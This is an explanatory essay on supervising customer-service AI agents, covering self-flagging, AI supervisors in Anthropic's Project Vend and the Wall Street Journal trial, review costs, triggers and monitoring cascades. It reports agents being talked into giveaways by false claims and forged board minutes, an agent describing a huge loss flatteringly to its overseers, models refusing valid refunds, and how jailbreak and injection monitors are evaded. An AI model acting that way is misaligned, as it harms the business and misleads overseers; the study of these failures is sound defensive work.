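A company can avoid paying for a separate supervisor by telling the agent to flag its own conversations. This is the weakest arrangement, because whatever leads the agent to break a rule can also stop it from flagging the breach. If the agent accepts a customer's false claim that a manager approved a late refund, it will treat the refund as within policy and have no reason to flag it.

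An agent's record on its other mistakes can hide this weakness. Suppose it flags 80% of its accidental errors, such as refunding the wrong item. The retailer might expect it to also flag 80% of the refunds that customers talked it into, but its judgment failed in those conversations, so it could easily flag none. A separate supervisor might believe the same story, though it would have to be persuaded separately.

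Self-flagging is more useful when the cause of a problem doesn't also distort how the agent sees the problem. For example, an agent can notice that an order lookup failed, that a question falls outside its instructions, or that a customer wants to speak to a person.

An episode in Andon Labs' safety report comes close to testing self-flagging. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 held a "Happy Hour" promotion and sold 50 dollars of store credit for one dollar. A customer, whom the report calls Ben, asked for a thousand of these credits. The agent agreed to sell him 50,000 dollars of credit for 1,000 dollars, then let him pay with the new credit. It also offered another customer a Tesla Cybertruck for a dollar.

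The agent alerted Andon Labs only after someone asked whether the promotion was financially viable. The alert was partly useful, because it put the cost of the goods at about $493,345 against $40 of revenue, and the exchange that followed led the agent to cancel orders. But the agent also described Ben as an investor who had provided a "major cash injection", and said it risked bankruptcy without that money. It reported high customer trust, citing scores that it had been adding to its messages because a customer had asked it to. The agent had the figures that showed the loss, yet interpreted them much as its customers would have liked. A program that compared the price of store credit with its face value would have stopped the first sale.

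Agents also forget rules, and an agent can't report a breach of a rule it has forgotten. Luna, the AI manager of Andon Market, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote itself and needed a reminder before dismissing the worker.

### Project Vend

Anthropic tried using a second agent whose job was to say no in a shop in its own offices. This seems like the natural improvement if self-flagging is weak.

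In the first phase, in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop for staff in San Francisco, and the shop lost money. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Employees talked it into numerous discount codes and got some items free, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius praised the point and said it would stop offering discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

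Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 and was managed by another AI agent, a chief executive named Seymour Cash. Seymour set targets, and Claudius had to report to it in a shared chat channel. In one message, Seymour required its approval for every financial decision and a margin of at least 50% on every price.

After Seymour arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away halved. Seymour also refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many, which implies more than 800. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled.

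The approval rate doesn't by itself prove that Seymour was too lenient, because some customers presumably deserved a concession and Anthropic doesn't report how many. The move from discounts to refunds is better evidence, because a refund gives up the whole price rather than part of it. Anyone who counted only discounts would have judged Seymour very successful, but Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money despite Seymour.

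Anthropic suspects that many of the agents' problems arose because they were trained to be helpful and so made business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. Seymour also had many of Claudius's blind spots, which Anthropic finds unsurprising because both ran on the same model. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, neither agent objected. An employee had to tell them that American law has banned onion futures since 1958. The two agents also sometimes chatted all night, with messages about "eternal transcendence", until Anthropic gave Seymour firmer instructions.

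Claudius still accepted claims without evidence. During a vote on the chief executive's name, one employee said their whole part of the organisation had backed a particular option. Claudius accepted this, and after further suggestions it announced that a human colleague, Mihir, had been elected chief executive. The people overseeing the project had to restore Seymour to the role.

Anthropic made Claudius check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them, and considers this one of the most effective changes. Better instructions also reduced unwise discounts. But staff had meanwhile grown tired of asking for discounts, largely because, Anthropic thinks, they had moved on to other tricks. The number of successful requests can therefore fall simply because customers have changed their approach.

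### The boardroom coup at the Wall Street Journal

In November 2025 Anthropic let the Wall Street Journal test one of the machines in the Journal's newsroom for about three weeks. Joanna Stern of the Journal described the trial in an article republished by To Vima. The first version of Claudius ran on Sonnet 3.7 and had no chief executive. It kept to its rules while only a few people could talk to it, but became easier to manipulate after nearly 70 journalists joined. One reporter spent more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it declared a free-for-all. A colleague then cited an invented company rule, and Claudius cut every price to zero. It ended up more than 1,000 dollars in the red.

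The second version ran on Sonnet 4.5 with Seymour in charge. Seymour ended the giveaways, and for a while Claudius rejected requests for lower prices. Then the reporter who had used the Soviet story returned with forged company papers, including board minutes. According to the papers, the board had suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions and halted sales for profit. Claudius told Seymour, and after some confused discussion between them, Seymour accepted the decision and everything was free again.

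The supervisor received the forgery from the agent it was supposed to control, so the agent's account reinforced the customer's words. This didn't require Claudius to be disloyal. Andon Labs had earlier reported on a deployment in which a chief executive agent supervised two others, and in months of operation the company saw no subordinate try to overrule or sidestep the chief executive. That obedience gives little protection if a subordinate can pass on a forged instruction without knowing it is forged.

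A company can check its own records to find out whether it has a board and who sits on it. Seymour instead tried to find out by talking to Claudius. If a hard rule had let only named staff change Seymour's powers, it would not have mattered how convincing the forgery was.

Another possible explanation, according to Anthropic and Andon Labs, is that Claudius lost track of its goals as its context window (the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once) filled up with conversation. Anthropic also said the model had fewer guardrails than the versions it offers to users.

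### How much weight the trials can bear

Project Vend shows in detail how an AI supervisor can fail, but it gives no reliable rate of failure. Anthropic did not run a second shop without a chief executive at the same time for comparison. Around the time Seymour arrived, it also upgraded the model, rewrote instructions, added tools and opened new locations. More locations probably meant more sales, which could explain some of the rise in refunds. The Journal's two versions are a slightly better comparison because they had mostly the same customers, but the model changed between them as well as the management. Both trials invited people to cause trouble, so a shop with ordinary customers should expect fewer such attempts.

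The models date from 2025, and Andon Labs' later businesses don't show whether an AI manager now supervises better. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the AI costs at least as much to run as the café takes in. A café can lose money for many reasons, so its losses are weak evidence about persuasion.

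The September 2026 simulation is more informative because its models made the opposite mistake. Opus 5.5 refused customers refunds, and Grok 4.7 refused most of the refunds customers asked for. Their goal was to make money, which gave them a reason to refuse. A supervisor with the same tendency would be hard to persuade, but it would also reject a valid claim from a customer whose headphones really did arrive broken. So a company can't judge a supervisor's resistance to persuasion only by counting the bad claims it rejects.

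### Would a newer model resist?

A supervisor built on a current model may be much harder to trick than one built on an older model. The best evidence for this among recent trials is a public challenge that the programmer Simon Willison describes. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an AI assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and try to make it reveal a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded.

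That result should reassure a company that wants an agent to keep passwords private. But if the attempts were independent and equally skilful, no successes in 6,000 attempts is still compatible with a success rate of up to about 1 in 2,000. At that rate, a retailer facing 10,000 attempts a month could see about five succeed.

The task was also easier than judging a refund. The assistant's instructions forbade it ever to reveal the secret on the basis of an email, so no message could count as a good reason. A refund supervisor has to accept some customers' claims, because some headphones do arrive broken, so it has to distinguish true claims from invented ones.

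A model can perform much worse when it has to judge plausible advice. EconoTimes' *Misleading Advice Drives 46.7% Relative Decline in Gemini 3.1 Pro Test Score* (2026) reports on a Google DeepMind experiment with Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 67.4% of the tasks normally and 36.0% when the user added plausible but wrong advice. Warning the model to watch for bad advice recovered only part of the loss. The advice came from the user the agent was trying to help, so a supervisor told to be sceptical might do better. Neither experiment tested customer service, but together they suggest that a model can be very good at obeying a fixed prohibition and much less reliable when it must decide whom to believe.

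Customers can also manipulate hard rules, for instance by claiming 49 dollars at a time to stay just under a limit, or when a rule depends on a field they filled in themselves. But a hard rule limits how much they can gain, because they have to stay within its conditions, and the retailer can work out the largest possible loss before launch. Ben obtained 50,000 dollars of credit from an agent that used its own judgment with no cap on the amount.

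That flexibility also helps honest customers. A customer who was in hospital when the parcel came needs a rule that allows for explanations, but a customer who invents a hospital stay can use the same rule. The retailer can limit its losses from false explanations by using code to cap the payout from any soft verdict.

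## Working out what it costs to review everything

A soft rule works only if a model or a person reads the conversation, so the retailer has to decide how many of its million conversations a month should get a full review, meaning a careful check of the whole conversation. Reviewing all of them takes computing power and staff time, causes delays, and requires extra handling of customers' personal data. The retailer should estimate each of these separately, because reducing one can increase another. For example, a smaller model lowers the computing bill but may send staff more false alarms.

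### Counting the tokens

Model providers charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Suppose each message takes 400 tokens, including any output from the agent's tools, and the supervisor's policy takes 3,000. A supervisor that reads a 12-message conversation once, after it ends, processes 3,000 + 12 × 400 = 7,800 tokens.

A supervisor that checks each of the agent's six replies before the customer sees it rereads the policy and the conversation so far each time. It reads two messages for the first reply, four for the second, and so on up to twelve. The total is 34,800 tokens, about 4.5 times as many as a single review of the whole conversation. With 40 messages, a single review takes 19,000 tokens and a review of every reply takes 228,000, which is 12 times as many.

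In general, let *n* be the number of agent replies, *m* the tokens per message and *p* the tokens in the policy. If the customer and the agent take turns, one review at the end reads

*p* + 2*mn* tokens.

The review of reply number *k* reads *p* + 2*mk* tokens. Adding these up from the first reply to the last gives

*np* + *mn*(*n* + 1) tokens.

The second formula contains *n*², so doubling the length of a long conversation roughly quadruples the reading. A longer conversation has more messages, and the supervisor reads each one more times on average. It reads the opening message *n* times and the last reply once, so the average is (*n* + 1)/2.

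The supervisor could read only the latest exchange each time. This would take 22,800 tokens for the 12-message conversation, and the total would grow in proportion to the conversation's length. But the supervisor would miss the contradiction if a customer said at message 3 that the parcel never arrived and at message 9 that it arrived broken.

### What the tokens cost

The table gives the monthly cost of reviewing a million 12-message conversations. The figures are based on December 2026 list prices from Anthropic's *Pricing*, Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* and OpenAI's price lists, and on an assumed length of 200 tokens per verdict. The batch column applies the half-price rate that providers offer for work that can wait.

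| Model | Price per million tokens, read / written | One review at the end | The same, in batches | Review of every reply | Every reply, with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $880 | $440 | $4,080 | $1,500 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $17,600 | $8,800 | $81,600 | $27,000 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3 / $15 | $26,400 | $13,200 | $122,400 | $40,500 |
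| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $35,200 | $17,600 | $163,200 | $54,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $70,400 | $35,200 | $326,400 | $102,000 |

Caching means the provider stores text it has already processed and charges less when the same text comes back. With Sonnet 5.5, storing text costs 25% more than the normal reading price, and each later reading costs a twentieth of the normal price. Of the 34,800 tokens in the six reviews, only 4,800 are new. The other 30,000 are repeats, including the policy, which stays in storage because a new conversation starts every few seconds. Caching therefore cuts the cost of reading from $69,600 to $15,000. In a 40-message conversation, the reading for checking every reply costs 12 times as much as for a single review without caching, and less than twice as much with it.

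These savings depend on customers answering promptly. At the cheaper storage rate, Anthropic keeps the text for five minutes, so a customer who goes to look for a receipt may make the supervisor pay to store the conversation again. (The Gemini figure includes a storage charge that Google introduces in January 2027.)

Longer verdicts also cost more, because written tokens are about five times the price of read ones, and providers bill a model's intermediate reasoning as written text. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested supervisors on about 6,200 simulated conversations in which agents used tools, many of which included attempts at misuse. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before a score multiplied the written tokens by between 38 and 113. It made one model slightly better at separating harmful conversations from harmless ones and the other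 slightly worse. If the retailer's 200-token verdicts grew 50-fold, it would pay $100,000 a month for the text Sonnet writes and $15,600 for the text it reads. Reasoning may help more with refund disputes than it did on that benchmark, so the retailer should test verdicts with and without it before paying for it.

### Is full review unaffordable?

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe filters that Google DeepMind built to detect people trying to use Gemini for cyberattacks. They warn that using a second model to monitor every interaction can be "extremely expensive", and could double the cost if the second model is as capable as the first.

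A supervisor that checks every reply does roughly double the cost. The retailer's agent has to read the policy and the conversation so far before each reply, which comes to about 32,400 tokens over six replies if its instructions are as long as the supervisor's. A supervisor on the same model reads 34,800. A single review at the end reads only about a quarter as much as the agent does, and costs half as much per token if it runs in batches. Running cheap checks first can reduce the bill much further.

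Whether doubling is expensive also depends on what the company was paying before. *Benchmarks to Assess Your Customer Service Costs* (Moncus, 2024), a Gartner study, puts the median cost of a contact at $13.50 with human help and $1.84 with self-service. One review by Sonnet 5.5 costs 1.8 cents, or about 0.13% of the human-handled contact. The most expensive option in the table, Fable 5.2 checking every reply without caching, costs 33 cents, which is 2.4% of a human-handled contact but 18% of a self-service one. That increase would matter to a company whose customers mostly ask simple questions.

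Prices may also rise. Google will double the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash on January 1, 2027, when an introductory offer ends. Gartner (2026) predicts that by 2030 generative AI will cost more than $3 for each customer problem it resolves, as data centres become more expensive, vendors stop subsidising their prices and companies give AI more complex work. If token prices rose tenfold, the Sonnet review would cost about 18 cents, which is still only about 6% of $3.

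Staff time costs far more than any of this. Customer service representatives in the United States earn a median of $21.53 an hour, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives*. If a person needs five minutes to review a conversation, a million reviews take about 83,000 hours and $1.8 million in wages, roughly a hundred times what Sonnet costs. Having people review only the 11,780 flags that the supervisor in the earlier example raises each month would take about 980 hours and cost $21,000, which is more than it costs to have Sonnet read every conversation.

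A company can afford to review all of its short text conversations if a model does it afterwards, and computing may well be the smallest cost. Full review is unaffordable if a person has to do it. The table leaves out the cost of the engineers who build and maintain the supervisor, and a small company could easily spend more on them than on tokens.

Phone calls cost more to review because the speech has to be transcribed. OpenAI charges $0.0045 a minute to transcribe a recording and $0.017 a minute to transcribe live speech. Transcribing a five-minute call therefore costs 2.3 or 8.5 cents, which alone is more than the cost of having Sonnet review a 12-message conversation. A company whose voice system already produces a transcript avoids this charge. Other companies can send the audio directly to a model that accepts it. Google counts 25 tokens per second of audio, so a five-minute call takes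 7,500 tokens, which would cost about 2.3 cents to process with Gemini 4 Neon.

### Coverage and detection

Coverage is the share of conversations that a supervisor reviews, and detection is the share of all violations that it catches. A supplier who advertises "100% of conversations reviewed" has stated only the coverage. If the supervisor picks conversations at random,

detection = coverage × catch rate.

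A weak check on every conversation can catch less than a strong check on some of them. Part of the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues tests whether a supervisor notices an agent obeying instructions that an attacker planted in material the agent read. With false alarms limited to 10%, a model with 2 billion parameters (a rough measure of its size) caught 46% of these cases, and a model with 27 billion from the same family caught 99.8%. The larger model would therefore catch slightly more by reading a random half of the conversations than the smaller one would by reading them all.

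The gap was narrower when a user split a harmful request into innocent-looking steps. The smaller model caught 78% of these attempts and the larger one 95%, so the larger model would have to read about 82% of conversations to catch as many as the smaller one does by reading them all. These were simulated attempts at misuse, and the percentages are weak evidence about refunds. But they show that the value of a cheap check depends heavily on the kind of violation, so the retailer has to measure catch rates on violations of its own rules.

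A fixed computing budget favours the cheaper model. The $880 that pays for Haiku to review every conversation would pay for Sonnet to review 5% of them. If those were a random 5%, Sonnet could catch at most 5% of the violations, and Haiku would almost certainly do better. The retailer can avoid this choice if it can afford the $17,600 for Sonnet to review everything, but it still faces the choice with human reviewers, who are much too expensive to read every conversation.

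### How long customers wait

Checking a reply or a refund before it goes out makes the customer wait while the check runs. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) measured this delay for agents that use tools. The agent, running on GPT-5.5, took 3.75 seconds per step without a supervisor. A supervisor that gave a decision and a reason added 1.57 seconds per step, or 42%. One that answered only "safe" or "unsafe" added 0.15 seconds, but a person handling its flags would have to work out the reason for each one.

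For the retailer's text chat, checking only the refund request would add about a second and a half once per conversation, which few customers would mind. Checking every reply would be more noticeable, because customers can wait longer to see any text than the check itself takes. Many chat windows show a reply while the model is still writing it, but if a supervisor has to approve the whole reply, the customer sees nothing until the agent has finished and the check has passed.

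Voice leaves much less time. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) notes that people typically leave gaps of a couple of hundred milliseconds between turns. Callers interrupt or lose interest when an agent is routinely slower. *HEART* (2026), a study of emotional-support conversations, sets a target of about one second for a voice agent to start speaking. It takes 150 to 300 milliseconds to recognise that the caller has finished and transcribe the words, and another 100 to 200 to produce the first sound. That leaves 500 to 750 milliseconds for all the models involved.

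The agent's own model can use up all of that. *When Patients Cut In* (2026) lists small models that take between 0.6 and 1.1 seconds to begin answering a 10,000-token prompt, a little longer than the retailer's policy and conversation combined. Running a second such model after the first had finished would roughly double the wait. The paper tests its voice agents with step-by-step reasoning switched off, because reasoning can add several seconds. There would be time for a supervisor to give a 0.15-second verdict, but not to explain it.

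A supervisor has more time to check an action than an ordinary reply. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, counts a reply as late after 2.75 seconds, or after 4 seconds if the agent had to use a tool. The tool takes up some of the extra time, since every system in the test was slower when it used one. An agent can also speak while the customer waits. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) found that OpenAI's voice model GPT-Live began 65% of the responses that depended on a tool's result before it had that result. The retailer's agent could say "Let me look at that order" while the supervisor checks the refund, as long as the phrase doesn't hint at the outcome.

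The retailer should time these waits from the caller's end. GPT-Live's timestamps left out about 1.4 seconds of the delay, most of which passed while the audio travelled through the network and OpenAI's service. A designer who relied on those timestamps would think there was time for a check when the caller was already waiting too long.

### What full coverage buys

The main benefit of reviewing everything is finding rare violations that a small sample mostly misses. If the agent sends one customer's parcel to a stranger each month, a supervisor that reads everything has a chance to catch each mistake. If it does, the company can still compensate the customer and fix the cause.

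Full coverage also helps to find patterns across customers. For example, two accounts might send the same photograph of broken headphones. Each claim would look reasonable by itself, and a 2% sample would have only a 1 in 2,500 chance of including both. But a supervisor that reads every conversation separately would miss the connection too. Pramod and colleagues make a similar point about harmful tasks divided among several agents, where no single agent's log shows the whole task. The retailer needs the supervisor to extract a few facts from each claim, such as the item, the stated fault and a fingerprint of the photograph. Ordinary code can then compare these facts across accounts very cheaply, but only for claims that the supervisor has read.

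A third benefit is a record for disputes. The retailer's logs already contain every promise the agent made, but finding one among six million messages is slow. If the supervisor notes each promise of money with its message number, staff can answer a complaint in minutes. They can also correct a wrong promise before the customer relies on it, which might have saved Jake Moffatt the cost of the second flight. The record can also hurt the company, because a flag that nobody acted on is evidence that the company could have known.

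### Personal data

Each review uses the customer's words again and often sends them to another company. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor a "surveillance mechanism" and treat its false alarms as an ethical question as well as a technical one. In their tests, most of the better-performing supervisors flagged between 28% and 48% of conversations in which the agent was about to refuse the harmful request anyway. In a real deployment, a person might then read a conversation that would have ended harmlessly.

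If the retailer has customers in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation requires it to have a legal basis for reviewing their conversations and to tell them about the review. It may use only the data it needs for the review's purpose and keep it only as long as necessary. The retailer can still review every conversation, but it must justify doing so for each purpose. Detecting refund fraud is a good reason to read every refund conversation, since a sample would miss most cases. A sample of a few thousand conversations would measure the agent's tone almost as well as reading them all, so measuring tone is a poor reason for full coverage.

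The verdicts are personal data too, and they can be more sensitive than the messages. A rule that flags distress will produce a list of customers who seem to be in a mental-health crisis. The retailer should restrict who can see those flags and delete them early.

Some precautions cost little. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each charge 10% more to process data in a chosen region, which would add $1,760 to Sonnet's monthly bill (Anthropic's own service offers this only for the United States). The retailer can also use software to remove names and card numbers and replace each address with a label before the supervisor reads a conversation. The supervisor couldn't notice a redirected parcel if addresses were removed completely. With labels, it can see that the agent changed the delivery address from "address A" to "address B" without seeing either address.

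## Choosing which conversations get a full review

Claude Sonnet 5.5 can review all of the retailer's conversations for $17,600 a month, but having people review them all would cost about $1.8 million, so the retailer has to choose which conversations a person reads. It also has to choose if it wants to use its most expensive model on only some conversations, or hold only some replies for a slow check.

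A trigger is a test that takes little compute and decides which conversations get a full review. It can be code that compares recorded facts with a limit, a model that reads the conversation, or a request from the customer-facing agent. The retailer can also run a random audit, a full review of conversations chosen by chance, regardless of the trigger's result.

| Way of choosing | Example | How someone could avoid review | What it misses |
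|---|---|---|---|
| Hard trigger | The refund is over $100, or the delivery address changed after the order | Stay under the limit | Harm done only through words |
| Model-judged trigger | A small model gives the conversation a high risk score | Change the wording | Problems the model doesn't recognise |
| The agent's request | The agent asks for a second opinion | Convince the agent that all is well | Mistakes the agent doesn't notice |
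| Chance | Software picks 2% of conversations | Only by luck | About 98% of violations |

Hard triggers suit actions with a recorded cost. If 4,000 of the retailer's 50,000 monthly refund requests are for more than $100, people can review all 4,000 for about $7,200 a month. Customers can't avoid this review by rewording a request, because the trigger depends on the amount, but a customer who learns the limit can ask for $95.

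A hard trigger can also depend on the type of action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent that can search and read files without a check, while most actions that could do more damage go to a model for approval. The retailer could let its agent look up orders without review, but send every refund, credit and account change to a supervisor. It should list the tools that may skip review rather than the tools that need it, so that any new tool is reviewed by default.

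A model-judged trigger can catch harm that doesn't show up in the records, such as a false promise, but it is a soft rule, so it can be manipulated. It works better if it reads both sides of the conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) tested this on filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When the filters read prompts and answers separately, paid testers found 13 serious ways past them in 695,000 attempts. When a single filter read each answer together with its prompt, they found two in 226,000. That is about half the rate, though two is a small number to rely on. Customer service has the same problem on a smaller scale. "Yes, that's fine" looks harmless unless the supervisor can see that the customer had just asked for half price.

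Letting the agent request a review of its own conversation takes almost no resources, but an agent that believes a false story won't request one. The retailer should therefore use requests to add reviews, but never skip a review because the agent didn't request it.

Random selection is the only method that nobody can influence from inside a conversation, but a small sample misses most rare violations. Random selection is also a poor way to decide which refunds to hold before payment. Kramár and colleagues note that attackers can exploit a randomised defence by repeating a request until one succeeds.

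The audit rate can be higher for conversations that are more likely to contain violations. Suppose 1,500 of the retailer's 2,000 monthly violations occur in the 50,000 conversations with a refund request. A flat 2% audit covers 20,000 conversations and includes about 40 violations. Auditing 20% of the refund conversations and 1% of the rest takes slightly fewer reviews, 19,500, and includes about 305 violations. To estimate the total from this sample, the retailer has to count each violation found in a refund conversation as five and each of the others as 100.

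### How brokerage firms choose which messages to read

American brokerage firms had to make this choice when their staff started using email. Regulators had once required firms to review all of their brokers' correspondence about securities transactions. In 1998 they let firms design their own review procedures, because the growth of email had made the old requirement difficult to meet. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 07-59* (2007) gives guidance on how to choose. (FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, oversees these firms.)

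Some subjects always need attention, however small the firm's budget. For example, firms have to identify and report customer complaints, and someone has to give written approval for order errors and changes to an account's designation. These requirements resemble hard triggers that send every conversation involving a refund or account change to full review.

For other messages, a firm can use a list of sensitive words and phrases, a random sample, or both. FINRA tells firms to keep the list confidential, restrict access to it and check periodically whether it still works. The software also needs to ignore standard disclaimers, or it will flag every email saying that the firm "does not guarantee" something.

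The notice sets no minimum percentage for random samples, but the amount has to be reasonable for the firm's size, business and customers. A firm may review a larger share of messages from an employee with a disciplinary record. The retailer could do the same for a new version of its agent, or for a type of request that has recently gone wrong.

FINRA recommends considering a combination because word lists have known gaps. At the time, they couldn't detect words in encrypted attachments or images, and a broker could evade them by avoiding the listed words. A language model is harder to evade because it can recognise a paraphrase, but a customer can still evade it by finding one wording that gets a low score. The advice on secrecy also applies to the retailer, which should keep its review limits out of the customer-facing agent's instructions because a customer may persuade the agent to reveal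 them.

The notice is guidance and gives no catch rate for either method. A later enforcement case shows how the methods can fail. According to *FINRA Fine for Raymond James a Timely Reminder*, by Behavox, a vendor of monitoring software, brokers at one firm chose which of their own emails their managers would review, and the firm changed its word list only to reduce false alarms. A retailer could easily make the second mistake, because reviewers see and complain about every false alarm, but nobody sees the violations that the trigger misses. If the retailer adjusts its trigger only in response to complaints, the catch rate will tend to fall.

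### What a cascade costs

A cascade is a series of checks in which a cheap one sees everything and passes on only what it finds suspicious. If the cheap check costs *c*₁ per conversation, the expensive one costs *c*₂, and the cheap check passes on a share *a*, the average cost per conversation is

*c*₁ + *a* · *c*₂.

At the retailer's prices, a review costs 0.088 cents with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 1.76 cents with Sonnet. If Haiku reviews every conversation and sends 10% of them to Sonnet, the average cost per conversation is 0.088 + 0.1 × 1.76 = 0.264 cents, or $2,640 a month, against $17,600 for Sonnet alone. The total can't fall below $880 a month, because Haiku still has to review every conversation.

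Dividing the formula by *c*₂ gives the cost as a fraction of using the expensive check on everything:

*c*₁/*c*₂ + *a*.

A cascade saves money only if this sum is less than 1. For Haiku and Sonnet it is 0.05 + 0.10, or 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade with less favourable numbers. Its first stage cost about a third as much as its second and passed on about 10% of traffic. The formula gives a total cost of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, of which the first stage accounts for 0.33/0.43, or 77%, the same share the paper reports. Here, halving the price of the expensive model would save only about 12%, so a designer should look for a cheaper first stage instead.

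The whole system used 5.4 times less computing than the single filter it replaced, but only part of that reduction came from the cascade. A newer second-stage model would have cut computing threefold by itself, so the cascade accounts for a reduction of about 1.8 times. The formula gives about 2.3 times because its inputs are rounded, so it predicts the reduction only roughly.

### First stages that are almost free

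For their final system, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the first stage with a probe. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes as it processes text. The model already computes these to write its answer, so the probe adds only its own arithmetic. The paper estimates that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate filter with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

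The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic on for further review, and the system used about one-fortieth as much computing as the original single filter. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests but did not act on its verdicts. It was the hardest of the tested systems to get past, and testers found one serious way around it in about 198,000 attempts.

The retailer shouldn't adopt that flag rate as a target. Flagging 0.05% of a million conversations gives 500 flags, but 2,000 of the retailer's conversations contain violations. Even if every flag were correct, the retailer would miss three-quarters of the violations. A very low flag rate makes sense for weapons requests because they make up a tiny share of what people ask an AI model.

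Kramár and colleagues used a probe slightly differently in their work on cyberattack filters for Google's Gemini. Their cascade clears requests with very low probe scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends only the rest to a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They report that the cascade used Flash on about 8% of cases and made fewer errors than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost.

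Those two figures are hard to reconcile. By the formula, using Flash on 8% of cases should cost at least a twelfth as much as using it on all of them, unless those cases were much shorter than average. An appendix gives the share as about 3%, which would still cost about a thirty-third as much. The error estimates are also uncertain enough that the cascade may not be more accurate than Flash. The result is good evidence that a probe can make most of the decisions cheaply, but weak evidence for any exact saving.

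A company that rents its model usually can't use a probe, because the activations stay on the provider's computers. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can read the activations, but it needs engineers and labelled violations to train the probe. Most retailers will have to choose between a cheap rented model and an older kind of text classifier.

*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tests older classifiers for detecting jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. These classifiers count words and short strings of characters, and they run on ordinary processors. The cheapest cost 17 cents per million prompts. On types of attack that appeared in the training data, the classifiers performed about as well as language models trained for the task.

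### When the first stage is confidently wrong

The same classifiers did much worse on unfamiliar attacks. In a cascade that passed on only uncertain cases, the lightweight first stage labelled 2,307 of 3,196 new attacks harmless with high confidence, so it did not pass them on. Majhi and colleagues widened the range of scores that counted as uncertain, which only partly solved the problem. When the small language model in the next stage received all the attacks, it caught 97.5% of them, but it also flagged about 40 of the 100 harmless prompts in the test.

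A classifier of this kind gives little weight to words that weren't in its training data, so it treats a new attack like a prompt with nothing suspicious in it. A retailer that trains a trigger on last year's refund fraud has the same problem with this year's tricks, and can't rely on the trigger to give them an uncertain score.

Fixed text patterns can cause trouble even when they appear to save a lot of money. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran et al., 2026) studied ways to detect coding agents that take unauthorised actions, such as sending private data elsewhere. In one cascade, 847 text patterns checked every step the agent took, and only the 25.8% of steps they couldn't settle went to a language model. Because the patterns cost essentially nothing to run, the cascade cut the cost of checking by 74.2%.

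The cascade also performed much worse than the language model alone. In a test with 108 harmful and 108 harmless runs, the model alone caught 95.4% of the harmful runs and flagged 5.6% of the harmless ones, while the cascade caught 75.9% and flagged 44.4%. Many of the patterns matched ordinary code that came before any violation, and the cascade didn't send cases to the model when the pattern results seemed certain.

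For 1,000 harmless runs of about 13 steps each, the cascade would save about $3 in model fees but produce 388 more false alarms. Reviewing them would cost about $700 if a person spent five minutes on each at the wage used earlier.

This result isn't evidence against hard triggers based on company records, because the patterns in StepShield checked text that the agent had written. The retailer can also use hard triggers only to add reviews, so a large refund gets a review and a small one still goes to the model-judged trigger.

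A weak first stage can also fail by passing nearly everything to the next stage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of small models that make quick decisions, describes two cascades that judge the output of language models. One cut costs by 70–80% and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. The other passed on between 92.3% and 100% of items, because its first judge did little better than chance and seldom reached the confidence needed to decide. With Haiku as the first stage and Sonnet as the second, passing on everything would cost 5% more than using Sonnet alone.

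The survey concludes that the stages of a cascade should make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the mistakes of their probe and their language model differed more than those of two language models. When their probe passes a request on to the language model, the final score is 55% the probe's score and 45% the language model's, so a strong warning from the probe still affects the final score if the language model disagrees.

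### Letting a second stage clear flags

In many cascades, the second stage makes the final decision. It receives only conversations that the first stage flagged, so it can clear a flag but can't find a violation that the first stage missed. Adding it can only reduce false alarms and increase misses, or leave either unchanged.

Claude Code's auto mode shows the size of both effects for a coding agent. A fast check either allows or flags each action that reaches it, leaning towards blocking. If the action is flagged, the same model reviews it again with step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic tested the stages on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send out private data.

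| | Harmless actions blocked | Real unwanted actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

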